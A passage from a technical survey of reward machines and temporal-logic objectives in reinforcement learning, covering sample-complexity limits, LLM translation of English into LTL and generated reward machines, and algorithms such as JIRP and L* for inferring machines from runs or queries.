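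Long-run average reward works for both of these specifications. A machine that gives 1 at every step after the robot reaches the office has an average reward equal to the probability of reaching it. But Alur and colleagues proved that no machine reading only labels can do the same for □◇charger in every environment, because it must reward frequent visits more than rare ones. They left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could do so.

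*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that it can. The machine records every transition the agent has experienced and uses them to find regions where the agent could stay forever and satisfy the specification. For each such region, it fixes one action per state. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while it follows these actions, no matter how rarely they take it to the charger. If it deviates, the rewards stop until it discovers a new transition.

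The machine is far too large to build in full. A grid of 100 cells and a two-state automaton give 200 combined states, so with four actions there are 200 × 4 × 200 = 160,000 conceivable transitions, and the machine needs states for every subset of them. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

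### Why no number of samples is enough

A translation that preserves the optimum doesn't limit how long learning will take. The usual standard for such a limit is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

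Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Reach the office within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the office", "never enter the cellar" and □◇charger are not. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility result for safety specifications.

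The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. The agent starts in a room with two buttons. One button takes it to the goal with probability p, the other takes it to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The second environment has the buttons swapped. The best policy reaches the goal with certainty, but until the agent has left the room at least once, it can only guess which button is right. The number of samples N must therefore satisfy

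N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this is at least 16 samples for p = 0.1, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment, even though each has only three states and two actions.

Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms in this environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because events far in the future hardly affect the return, but the agent may then be solving a different task, as with options A and B.

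### What a designer can do instead

The simplest remedy is to set a deadline. "Visit the charger at least once every 50 steps, for 10,000 steps" is finitary, and an ordinary reward machine can express it. If the training program ends the episode after 10,000 steps, the machine needs 50 states to count the steps since the last visit, plus a terminal state for violations. But the designer has to choose the 50-step limit, and a robot that returns every 60 steps violates the specification.

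Another remedy is to supply knowledge about the environment. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that has a PAC guarantee if the user provides the smallest transition probability. They also cite one that returns a policy and the best error bound it can prove within a time limit, though the bound may be 1, which is uninformative.

A designer can also accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems, using γ = 1 − 1/k and an accuracy of 1/k in round k. With probability 1, every policy after some round is optimal, but the designer cannot tell when that round has been reached. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a fully observed state.

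*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) covers only specifications that an agent can still satisfy after any finite history, and only environments where the agent can get from every state to every other. Such environments have no traps like those in options A, C and D. The agent learns in a single continuing run without resets, which suits a robot that won't be returned to its starting point.

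### Training one policy for many specifications

The methods described so far train a policy for one fixed formula. DeepLTL trains a single policy that can follow formulas that were not in its training. The agent trains on random sequences of things to reach and things to avoid, earning 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. Given a new formula, the program builds the LDBA and lists every path to a cycle through an accepting state. It turns each path into a reach-and-avoid sequence, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value.

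Jackermeier and Abate trained each agent for 15 million steps in a grid of letters and two continuous navigation environments. On 16 complex finite tasks, DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00. On each of six □◇ tasks, it completed more cycles per episode than GCRL-LTL, the only earlier method that could handle them. For example, it completed 17.8 cycles against 6.7 on one letter task, and 4.2 against 3.1 on one task with coloured zones.

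These counts measure how quickly an agent completes the cycle, not how likely it is to keep repeating it forever. By this measure, option A would score higher than option B in any episode shorter than 30 steps.

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list all the paths before it can act. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) introduces SemLTL, which builds each state only when the agent reaches it. SemLTL labels each state with what remains to be done. For □◇charger, the remaining task never changes, so the state also contains a second formula, ◇charger. When the robot reaches the charger, this second formula becomes true, the automaton accepts, and the formula resets.

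The policy receives numbers computed from these formulas. One number, trueness, treats each temporal part of a formula as a separate yes-or-no variable and gives the fraction of combinations that make the formula true. The formula "eventually red, and eventually always yellow" has a trueness of 1/4. Visiting red leaves only the second part and raises trueness to 1/2, which signals that red is useful now. Trueness can mislead, because the impossible task "eventually red, and never red" also scores 1/4. Other numbers indicate what will matter after the next event.

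The table compares the two systems by success rate on finite tasks and by accepting visits per episode on infinite ones. "Timeout" means DeepLTL had not chosen its first action after 600 seconds.

| Task | Automaton states | States SemLTL built | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, finite: complete one of six four-step sequences, avoiding one letter | 1,072 | 6.8 | timeout | 0.91 |
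| Zones, finite: complete one of eight four-step sequences, avoiding one colour | 1,162 | 6.7 | timeout | 0.79 |
| Zones, finite: complete one of three three-step sequences, with something to avoid at each step | 83 | 5.1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Zones, infinite: visit five zones in order, then stay in one | 34 | 7.3 | 914 | 2,503 |
| Zones, infinite: respond to triggers under five rules | 38 | 7.0 | timeout | 3.7 |

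DeepLTL did slightly better on the 83-state task, where it could list all the paths. The timeout on an automaton with only 38 states shows that the number of paths matters more than the number of states.

Looking ahead can also determine whether the agent completes a task at all. Abate and colleagues built a small warehouse in which the agent had to fetch a parcel and then a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. Each tool was in a different room, both rooms had parcels, and the agent couldn't leave a room after entering it. An agent that considered only the parcel chose the right room half the time, while SemLTL learned to choose correctly. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) nevertheless reports that an agent that considers only the next subgoal generalises better than existing methods. It argues that the main difficulty is the number of possible combinations of propositions, not the structure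 of the formula. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) addresses this difficulty by giving the policy a Boolean formula for each automaton transition, whereas DeepLTL uses an unstructured list of labels.

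## Generating a machine from a natural-language description

Writing a temporal-logic formula or a planning model takes training that most people who want a robot to do something don't have, but they can describe the task in ordinary language. A language model can then translate the description into a formula, which a compiler turns into a reward machine, or it can write the machine's states, edges and rewards directly.

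A compiler that builds the machine from a formula ensures that every label leads from each state to exactly one next state, so any mistake must be in the formula or the propositions. But the formula doesn't include rewards for partial progress, so the designer has to add them. A language model that generates the machine directly can supply these rewards too, but it can also produce an invalid machine, for example one with two different outcomes for the same label in the same state.

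Both routes go through similar stages. The model extracts propositions from the description and writes the transitions, either as a formula or as edges. Each proposition then needs a detector. A second model or a person looks for mistakes, and ideally the person who wanted the task done approves the result. Suppose the description is "bring hot coffee to the office without breaking anything". Several things can go wrong:

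| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition | No edge for "decoration" | The agent earns the full reward for a delivery that breaks things |
| Wrong temporal operator | ◇(coffee ∧ office) instead of ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) | Only a cell that is both coffee station and office would earn the reward |
| Unstated precondition | The agent needs a cup first | The machine has no stage for fetching the cup |
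| Undetectable proposition | "Hot", for a robot with only a camera | The machine advances on guesses |

A machine with any of these errors would still run.

### Translating English into temporal logic

Researchers have worked on this translation since the 2000s. The first systems used grammar rules and templates, so they accepted only a restricted form of English. Neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas could handle more variety but were still sensitive to phrasing. In 2023, nl2spec prompted a large language model for a formula, which the user could correct over several rounds. NL2TL, from the same year, fine-tuned a smaller model on sentence–formula pairs that larger models had generated. Large language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026).

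Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, measured how accurate these models are. They generated 897 random LTL formulas and 578 logically equivalent rewrites. Fixed rules turned each formula into stilted but exact English, and three language models each paraphrased the result, giving 5,900 sentence–formula pairs. The sentences used placeholders such as "prop_1", so the models under test only had to get the logic right. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula.

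| Model | Correct without examples in the prompt | Correct with a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

These were recent models in mid-2026, and the test was harder than most reward-machine tasks. The formula for building a bridge has 11 symbols and at most two nested temporal operators, while the random formulas had up to 80 symbols and nine nested operators. Accuracy fell as formulas became more complex. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the size of the formula's automaton cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half. The length of the English sentence made little difference, so a task that needs a lot of memory is more likely to be mistranslated than a simple one, even if its description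 is shorter.

Accuracy also fell when the models had to connect everyday words to propositions. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct on 48.4% of instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, such as "eventually reach the blue region". Part of this drop may come from errors in the English sentences, which GPT-5.4-mini had rewritten as natural instructions. In the main test, the paraphrasing models were told to preserve the exact meaning, but people still had to rewrite 29.3% of the paraphrases. Those corrections raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points.

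### The mistakes translators make

*RESTL*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Fang, Jin and colleagues, gives examples of two common errors in translating requirements into signal temporal logic, which adds numerical measurements and time limits to the usual operators. One requirement said that a signal "remains" below 0.3 for a certain period. A fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B model used "eventually" instead of "always", so a single moment below 0.3 would have satisfied the formula. Another requirement said that a car should brake within two seconds if its rear radar detects an obstacle and it is in reverse gear. The model left out the gear condition, so a car driving forwards would also have to brake whenever the radar detected something behind it.

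RESTL reduces such errors with further training. Four reward models score each formula on its propositions, its meaning, its length and its overall similarity to a reference formula, and the translator is trained by reinforcement learning to increase a weighted sum of the scores. In samples of 100 formulas, operator errors fell from 39 to 15 and proposition errors from 19 to 6. RESTL's output scored 68% on one dataset and 60% on another in a symbol-by-symbol comparison with the reference formulas. This comparison ignores meaning, so it doesn't show what share of the formulas were correct. The strongest general-purpose models tested were GPT-4 and an early DeepSeek model, so the results don't show whether a specially trained small model would still beat the best current ones.

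Newer models make some of the same mistakes. *ReasonSTL* (2026) analysed 75 incorrect translations by GPT-5.4. In 40% of them, the model misused a temporal operator, typically by turning a phrase such as "rises above" into a formal event when the requirement was only that a value be above a threshold. In about 35% it got a number or unit wrong, and in about 35% it confused the names of signals. Some translations had more than one error.

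Errors of meaning can far outnumber errors of syntax. In a set of failed translations from *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the most common errors were omitting part of the requirement (32 cases) and formulating a proposition incorrectly (29). In 23 cases the formula could be true even when the requirement was violated, but only two had invalid syntax. Errors of meaning are difficult to check for automatically. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out, for a related logic, that standard parsers can detect syntax errors but not a valid formula with the wrong meaning. However, syntax errors were the main errors of open-weight models without special training in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which tested translation into alternating-time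 temporal logic.

### Writing propositions and edges directly

Parac and Ardon tested direct generation with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, on 12 tasks in three environments. They first gave the model all the task descriptions for an environment and asked for one shared set of propositions. In every run, the propositions could express everything the tasks required, although they sometimes divided up the environment differently. For GeoGrid, the grid of coloured shapes, the model proposed one proposition for each of the six objects instead of three for colours and two for shapes. With five colours and five shapes, this approach would need 25 propositions instead of ten.

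The model then wrote a machine for each task, ten times over. Parac and Ardon counted a machine as correct if it accepted the same minimal sequences of labels as an expert's machine, for sequences of up to 15 labels. (For a task that repeats forever, they compared the sequences that complete one cycle.)

| Propositions | Form of the answer | Correct machines |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | One machine per independent subtask | 120 of 120 |
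| Written by the model | One machine per independent subtask | 114 of 120 |
| Written by an expert | A single machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |

All six failures in the second row were malformed machines, such as nondeterministic ones. A program can detect these and prompt the model again.

When the model had to write a single machine, it failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps can be done in several orders. One task was to open a drawer and a window, both of which start locked. Each can be locked, unlocked or open, so a single machine has to cover nine combinations and all the transitions between them. The model can more easily write two three-state machines and have a program combine them.

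The prompts also contained much expert knowledge. For each environment, Parac and Ardon wrote a list of physical constraints, for example that a locked drawer won't open. They also included some advice on machine design, such as an instruction in the 3D collection task to add failure edges for objects that the agent picks up in the wrong order. The prompts therefore supplied the preconditions that the task descriptions left unstated, and the model may do worse in an environment for which nobody has written such a list.

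### Choosing the rewards

Parac and Ardon fixed the reward values in their instructions. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, let the language model choose them. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for all their training experiments except one set of grid tasks. Their prompt asked for a compact machine with intermediate rewards that would guide the agent towards the goal. For a task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square, the model wrote this machine:

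| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no key | has key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁, has key | door open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁, has key | no longer has key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂, door open | at goal | u₃ | 1.0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. Without the penalty in the third row, an agent could earn 0.2 repeatedly by picking up the key and dropping it. The penalty cancels nearly all of that reward, but with γ = 0.99, each pickup and drop still gains about 0.002 because the penalty comes a step later and is discounted.

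Creus Castanyer and colleagues sketch a proof that such rewards preserve the optimal policy. The proof assumes that no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and that the final reward is larger than anything the agent can earn without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the condition on loops, but the one they print for robot-arm tasks does not. In that machine, approaching an object earns 0.20 and grasping it earns 0.40. Letting go subtracts 0.40 and returns the machine to u₀, so each loop earns 0.20. Fifteen loops earn 3.00, more than the 2.90 the machine gives for completing the task. The environment's own reward for success might still make completion worthwhile. Raising the penalty for letting go to 0.60 would remove the problem.

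The printed machine for a Minecraft-like task has a different error. It lists rewards for stone, iron and diamond on edges that don't exist, so read literally, it rewards only wood. The agent still learned the whole sequence, so the training code presumably attached the rewards to the right edges. A short program could find both errors by comparing the two lists of edges and adding up the rewards around each loop.

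### Supplying the detectors

In ARM-FM, the language model also writes the labelling function, as one short Python function per event. The prompt lists the simulator variables the code may use. The function for "has key", for example, checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key". Like hand-written detectors, this code needs access to the simulator's internal state.

Generated code can still test for the wrong thing. In a task with two locked doors, the function for "entered goal room" checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, which the model's comment calls an "example check". This check would give wrong answers on a map with the room elsewhere. The machine for this task is also flawed, because entering the room earns 0.3 and picking up the ball earns 1, but both events lead to the same final state. If the ball is in the room, the agent receives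 0.3 on entry and can never earn the 1.

Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B to label images instead, and its accuracy varied widely. It was right about whether the cube was in the drawer in 99% of frames, but right about whether the window was fully open in only 59%, when always answering "no" would have been right in 64%. "The window is fully open" is a clear English phrase, so a model that proposes propositions from text could easily propose it. The designer has to test the detector on images with known labels to find out that it can't recognise this proposition.

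### Criticism, revision and approval

Creus Castanyer and colleagues paired each generator with a critic, a second model that looks for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that the agent could exploit. The critic either approves the machine or lists the changes it needs, and the generator tries again. A person can take over from the critic in any round. The key-and-door machine was correct after three rounds without human help, but other tasks needed some:

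- In one key-and-door task, the machine had no edge for an agent that drops the key. A person pointed this out, and the model added it.
- In a task with a corridor of rooms, the rewards were too rare. A person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
- In the robot-arm tasks, agents learned to grasp the object and then hold it without moving it to its destination. A person rescaled the rewards.

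The third problem became visible only after training had begun. The critic missed the first two, although its instructions covered that kind of error.

Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the formula back into English. The user compares this sentence with the original request and approves it before the system builds a controller. A language model also provides an explanation, but the user approves only the rule-based sentence. This is a sensible precaution, because a model might repeat the request and so hide a mistake in the formula. Literal English can also be ambiguous, however. A reader could take "eventually wood holds and eventually factory holds" to mean ◇(wood ∧ ◇factory), which requires that order, or ◇wood ∧ ◇factory, which doesn't. The team has not yet measured how well user approval prevents errors.

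Using another language model as the judge takes less effort but is less dependable. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families generate machines, code and state descriptions for 1,000 grid tasks. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 scored the results. Larger models generally did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the strongest. Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than at writing the code to detect events. The judge came from the same family as Qwen3-32B, and its scores don't measure whether agents could learn the tasks from these machines. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* found that the strongest proprietary models were the worst judges of translations in its tests, because they rejected too many correct paraphrases.

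### Training agents with the machines

In ARM-FM, the agent receives the machine's reward in addition to the environment's reward for completing the task. It also receives a description of the current machine state, such as "pick up a blue key", encoded as a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding). "Pick up a red key" has a similar embedding, so the agent can reuse what it learned about one key when it needs the other.

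On three difficult tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid environments with keys, doors and boxes, the agent with a generated machine achieved nearly perfect rewards. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent, the same agent with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly all made no progress. In Craftium, the Minecraft-like environment, the agent with a machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made little progress. On most tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, agents with a machine succeeded more often than agents rewarded only for success. All results are averages over three training runs.

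None of the competing agents received rewards for intermediate stages from a machine, so the results show that generated machines can make these tasks learnable, but not that they are as good as machines written by an expert. In a separate experiment, a single agent learned up to ten grid tasks at once. It did well when given both the machine's rewards and the embeddings, and much worse with only one of them. An agent trained on two tasks could also complete a third, new task made up of familiar steps.

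Parac and Ardon compared their method with three alternatives that had no reward machine. All the agents learned from existing recordings. One alternative imitated the recorded behaviour, another used a vision-language model to estimate progress on the whole task, and the third used a vision-language model to detect success. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Best alternative | With a reward machine |
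|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit three triangles in colour order | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Grid: visit all six objects in colour order | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Robot: open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Robot: close both and lock them | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Robot: put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 3D room: pick up three boxes in colour order | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 3D room: pick up three balls in colour order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.56 |

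These agents trained with expert-written machines and propositions, so Parac and Ardon tested generation and training separately. The comparison shows how much a correct machine helps, even with imperfect labels. Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole process, from sentence to trained agent, in these environments, though the high rate of correct machines suggests that it would often work.

On the closing task, which label errors affected most, another learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the same vision-model labels, so the labels were not the only limit on performance. But this second algorithm did worse than the original on both tasks with the cube.

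The method's belief over machine states also depends on error rates estimated from labelled recordings. When Parac and Ardon flipped 5% of the labels in the six-object grid task, success was 0.52 if they gave the method the correct error rate and zero if they gave it twice that rate. In their comparison of belief updates on the robot tasks, the new update used machines with extra states such as "unlocked", while the simpler updates used machines without them, so the improvement may come partly from the machines.

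### Using a generated automaton as a hint

If the environment already provides the true rewards, the agent doesn't have to rely on the generated machine. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) treat the language model's answer as a hint that the agent can override from experience. Their system, LARL-RM, prompts GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer as an expert on American traffic rules and list the steps for a task such as turning right. The model then matches the steps to propositions and writes a DFA that should accept every label trace earning a positive reward.

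A separate algorithm looks for the smallest reward machine that fits both the recorded rewards and this DFA. If the agent earns a positive reward on a trace that the DFA rejects, the DFA must be wrong. The system then shows the trace to the language model and asks for a new DFA. After a fixed number of requests, it drops any wrong DFAs and continues without the language model.

Because of this, the agent is almost certain to learn an optimal policy eventually, however bad the hints are, provided that episodes have at least

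m = max{2|M|(|A| + 1)n, |M|(|A| + 1)²}

steps. Here |M| and |A| are the sizes of the environment and the true reward machine, and n is the size of the largest generated DFA. For an environment with 100 states, a three-state reward machine and a four-state DFA, m is 3,200.

In two driving tasks, with five runs each, the hints made learning about 30% faster. In the second task, the first DFA required the car to pass through a particular junction, although the true reward machine allowed any route. When the car earned a reward by another route, the model removed the requirement. Without this correction, a wrong hint could make learning slower than having no hint. However, the system can't detect hints that are too permissive. For example, a DFA that accepts every trace doesn't help the agent, but the system keeps it because it never conflicts with the rewards.

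GPT-3.5-Turbo is now an old model, and a current one might give better hints. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality, but it requires the true rewards, which a designer specifying a new task doesn't have.

### What the description leaves open

Some errors come from ambiguity in the description rather than from the translation. "Open the drawer and the window" could mean that each must be open at some point, ◇drawer ∧ ◇window, or that both must be open at once, ◇(drawer ∧ window). An agent that opens the drawer, closes it and then opens the window satisfies only the first formula. Parac and Ardon's instructions remove the ambiguity by requiring the machine to go back a stage if the drawer closes again.

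The instruction "Don't enter the mail room until you have delivered the coffee" has a similar problem. The formula (¬mail) U delivered requires a delivery, so an agent that never moves violates it, although most English speakers would probably say the agent had obeyed the instruction.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* includes ambiguous sentences that should be translated into two formulas, one for each reading. For example, "The robots can reach the office" might mean that each robot can get there alone or that they can get there together. The models often merged the two readings into one formula or returned only one of them. A better system would describe a run on which the readings differ and ask the user whether that run should count as a success.

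Unstated requirements are harder to handle, and the systems treat them in opposite ways. Bayat and colleagues instruct the model not to add assumptions. Parac and Ardon ask it to include necessary preconditions even if the description omits them, and Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues ask for everything a traffic expert would know. If a user says only "bring me coffee", a strict translation lets the agent trample the decorations. A model that adds unstated requirements might protect the decorations, but it might also add a rule the user doesn't want, like the compulsory junction.

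Accuracy scores don't reveal these omissions, because the reference formula or machine comes from the same description. Asking the user to approve an English version of the formula only partly helps, because the user can see an unwanted rule there but has to think of a missing one.

Descriptions also rarely specify how to weigh one outcome against another. For example, "without breaking anything" doesn't set the penalty for breaking a decoration, which can determine whether the agent should attempt a delivery at all. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1, doing nothing earns 0, and the only route to the office carries a 5% risk of breaking a decoration, which ends the episode. If the penalty is 10, the trip's expected reward is 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 without discounting, so the agent should go. If the penalty is 20, the expected reward is −0.05, so the agent should stay.

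## Inferring a machine from recorded rewards or from questions

Some tasks already have rewards but no explicit rule behind them, for example when old code computes the rewards or a supervisor marks each run as a success or a failure. A program can infer a reward machine from recorded runs, each consisting of a label trace and the rewards earned along it. The program looks for the smallest machine that reproduces those rewards, because a machine with a separate state for every step of every run would also fit but would predict nothing about new runs.

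### Two states from three runs

Suppose the coffee task repeats. Each delivery earns 1, and the agent must then fetch another coffee. Leaving out the steps with empty labels, three runs look like this:

| Run | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | office, office | 0, 0 |
| 2 | coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | office, coffee, coffee, office | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

A machine with one state gives each label a fixed reward, so it can't reward the first office visit with 0 in run 1 and 1 in run 2. Two states are enough, and only one two-state machine fits all three runs. Run 2 shows that coffee leads from u₀ to a new state u₁, where the office earns 1. The next office visit earns 0, so a delivery must lead back to u₀. Run 1 shows that an office visit without coffee leaves the machine in u₀, and run 3 shows that a second coffee leaves it in u₁.

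If the agent had picked up only one coffee in run 3, the runs wouldn't determine what coffee does in u₁. A machine that gave a reward of 5 for a second cup would fit them just as well.

### Inferring the machine while the agent learns

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) combines this inference with training. Its algorithm, JIRP, trains the agent with a guess at the machine and compares the rewards the agent receives with those the machine predicts. If they differ, JIRP stores the run as a counterexample, infers the smallest machine that fits all the stored runs, and continues training with the new machine.

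Deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits a set of runs is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. JIRP can use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the formula has a solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* builds on the same encoding, which has four kinds of constraint:

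- The machine starts in its initial state.
- In each state, each label leads to exactly one next state.
- After each part of a recorded run, the machine is in the state that its transitions lead to.
- The reward for that state and the next label equals the recorded reward.

For the three runs above, the formula has no solution with k = 1, because reaching the office would have to give a reward of both 0 and 1 in the only state. With k = 2, the solution is the machine just described. The formula needs one variable for each combination of state, label and next state, which makes 8 in this example but 6,400 for five states and all 256 labels of the office vocabulary.

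State merging is faster. It starts from a tree with one state for each distinct beginning of a recorded run, which gives nine states here. It then merges pairs of states as long as the resulting machine still matches the recorded rewards. The start state can merge with the state after "office", but not with the state after "coffee", because the next visit to the office would have to earn both 0 and 1. Here, merging ends with the same two states. In general it may miss the smallest machine, and JIRP then loses its guarantee of finding an optimal policy.

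That guarantee also requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1 steps, where |M| and |A| are the sizes of the environment and the true machine. For an office grid of 108 cells and a three-state machine, this is about 2.6 × 10³³ steps. Far fewer should be enough, because the shortest run that exposes a wrong guess never repeats a combination of environment state, true machine state and guessed machine state. If it did, the agent could skip the steps between the repeats. The guessed machine is the smallest that fits, so it is no larger than the true one, and such a run has at most 108 × 3 × 3 = 972 steps.

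Xu and colleagues used state merging in their experiments and ran each method ten times. In a driving task, a car had to stop for exactly one time step at junctions on ordinary roads and not stop at all on priority roads. JIRP reached an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps, while two methods without a machine still received almost no reward after two million. In the office gridworld, JIRP needed 150,000 steps, and the other methods reached 60% of the best reward in 200,000. One of these methods, Q-learning with a list of the labels seen so far, was a weak competitor on tasks that depend on order because the list doesn't record the order of the labels.

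### Why a machine can fit every run and still be wrong

For the driving task, JIRP inferred a machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every trace possible on that map. This is enough for training there, but not for reusing the machine elsewhere.

Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can reach only through the coffee station. Every visit to the office follows a visit to the coffee station, so the smallest machine just rewards "office". This machine has no intermediate stage to help the agent learn, and on a map with a second door it would reward an agent that arrived without coffee. One remedy is to add negative examples, which are traces that the machine would accept but the environment can't produce. Someone has to choose how long these traces are, and the right length depends on the task.

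### Learning conditions instead of tables

The SAT encoding treats every label as a separate symbol, so what it learns about {coffee} doesn't apply to {coffee, mail}. In 2021, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues published ISA, a method that learns logical conditions such as "coffee ∧ ¬decoration", which also cover labels the agent hasn't seen. ISA uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that explains given examples. Some rules specify which edges exist, and others specify when an edge's condition fails.

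ISA needs only a label for each run, not numerical rewards. The label is one of three: goal reached, dead end reached or incomplete. The machine must end in its accepting state on runs that reached the goal, in its rejecting state on runs that reached a dead end, and in neither on incomplete runs. ISA adds states until some machine classifies every run correctly, and it provably finds a correct machine after finitely many steps.

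Before learning, Parac and colleagues shorten the traces by deleting empty labels and then immediate repetitions. This makes the search easier but removes information. If a task requires two coffees, "coffee, corridor, coffee, office" and "coffee, office" become the same trace, although only the longer run succeeds.

*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) searches for a machine whose states help predict the next observations in environments that the agent observes only partly. For example, if a button in one room opens a door in another, a state that records whether the agent has pressed the button helps predict whether the door will be open. Such a state can be useful even before the agent has earned any reward.

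### Asking questions with L*

The methods described so far use whatever runs the agent produces. L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead infers an automaton from the answers to questions it selects. A *membership question* asks whether a particular sequence belongs to the set that the unknown automaton accepts. An *equivalence question* asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer includes a sequence that shows the error.

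For a reward machine, the answer to a membership question can be the reward for the last label of a trace. L* collects the answers in a table. For the repeating coffee task, it looks like this:

| Trace so far | Reward if coffee comes next | Reward if office comes next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| office | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | 0 | 1 |
| coffee, coffee | 0 | 1 |
| coffee, office | 0 | 0 |

L* begins with the first row and extends it by one label at a time. The row for "office" matches the first row, so the machine stays in the same state. The row for "coffee" differs, so coffee leads to a new state. Extending "coffee" by another label gives only rows already in the table, so the table is *closed*. The table must also be *consistent*, meaning that two traces with the same row still have matching rows when both are extended by the same label. If they don't, L* adds a column that tells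 the two traces apart. Each distinct row becomes a state. After ten membership questions, this gives the same two-state machine as before.

A longer task may produce only zero rewards at first. If the reward requires coffee, then mail, then the office, no single label earns a reward after "nothing" or "coffee", so L* proposes a one-state machine that never gives a reward. The answer to the equivalence question is then a successful run, and L* adds its prefixes to the table.

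L* needs on the order of |Σ|n² + n log c membership questions and at most n − 1 equivalence questions. Here Σ is the set of symbols, n is the number of states and c is the length of the longest counterexample. For five states, |Σ|n² is 6,400 if all 256 labels are possible. If no cell in the office gridworld has two propositions, only nine labels can occur, and |Σ|n² falls to 225.

### An agent that answers its own questions

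L* assumes a teacher who knows the answers. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) give this role to the agent. Their membership questions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether "coffee, office" earns 0 and then 1. To answer one, the agent has to produce that label sequence in the environment. The algorithm trains the agent to do this with a temporary machine that gives a reward of 1 for each successive label in the question. If the agent hasn't produced the sequence after 500 episodes, the algorithm records "no", and corrects the answer if the sequence turns up later. For an equivalence question, the agent trains with the proposed machine until it receives a reward that differs from the machine's output.

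The table shows roughly how many training steps the agents needed to reach an optimal policy, averaged over ten runs. The letters stand for places in the grid.

| Task | Steps allowed | With L* | JIRP with a SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 1 million | 0.2 million | not reached |
| Office: b, c, a, then repeat | 2 million | 1.8 million | not reached |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 6 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
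| Minecraft-like: make a hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | not reached |
| Minecraft-like: make a spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | not reached |

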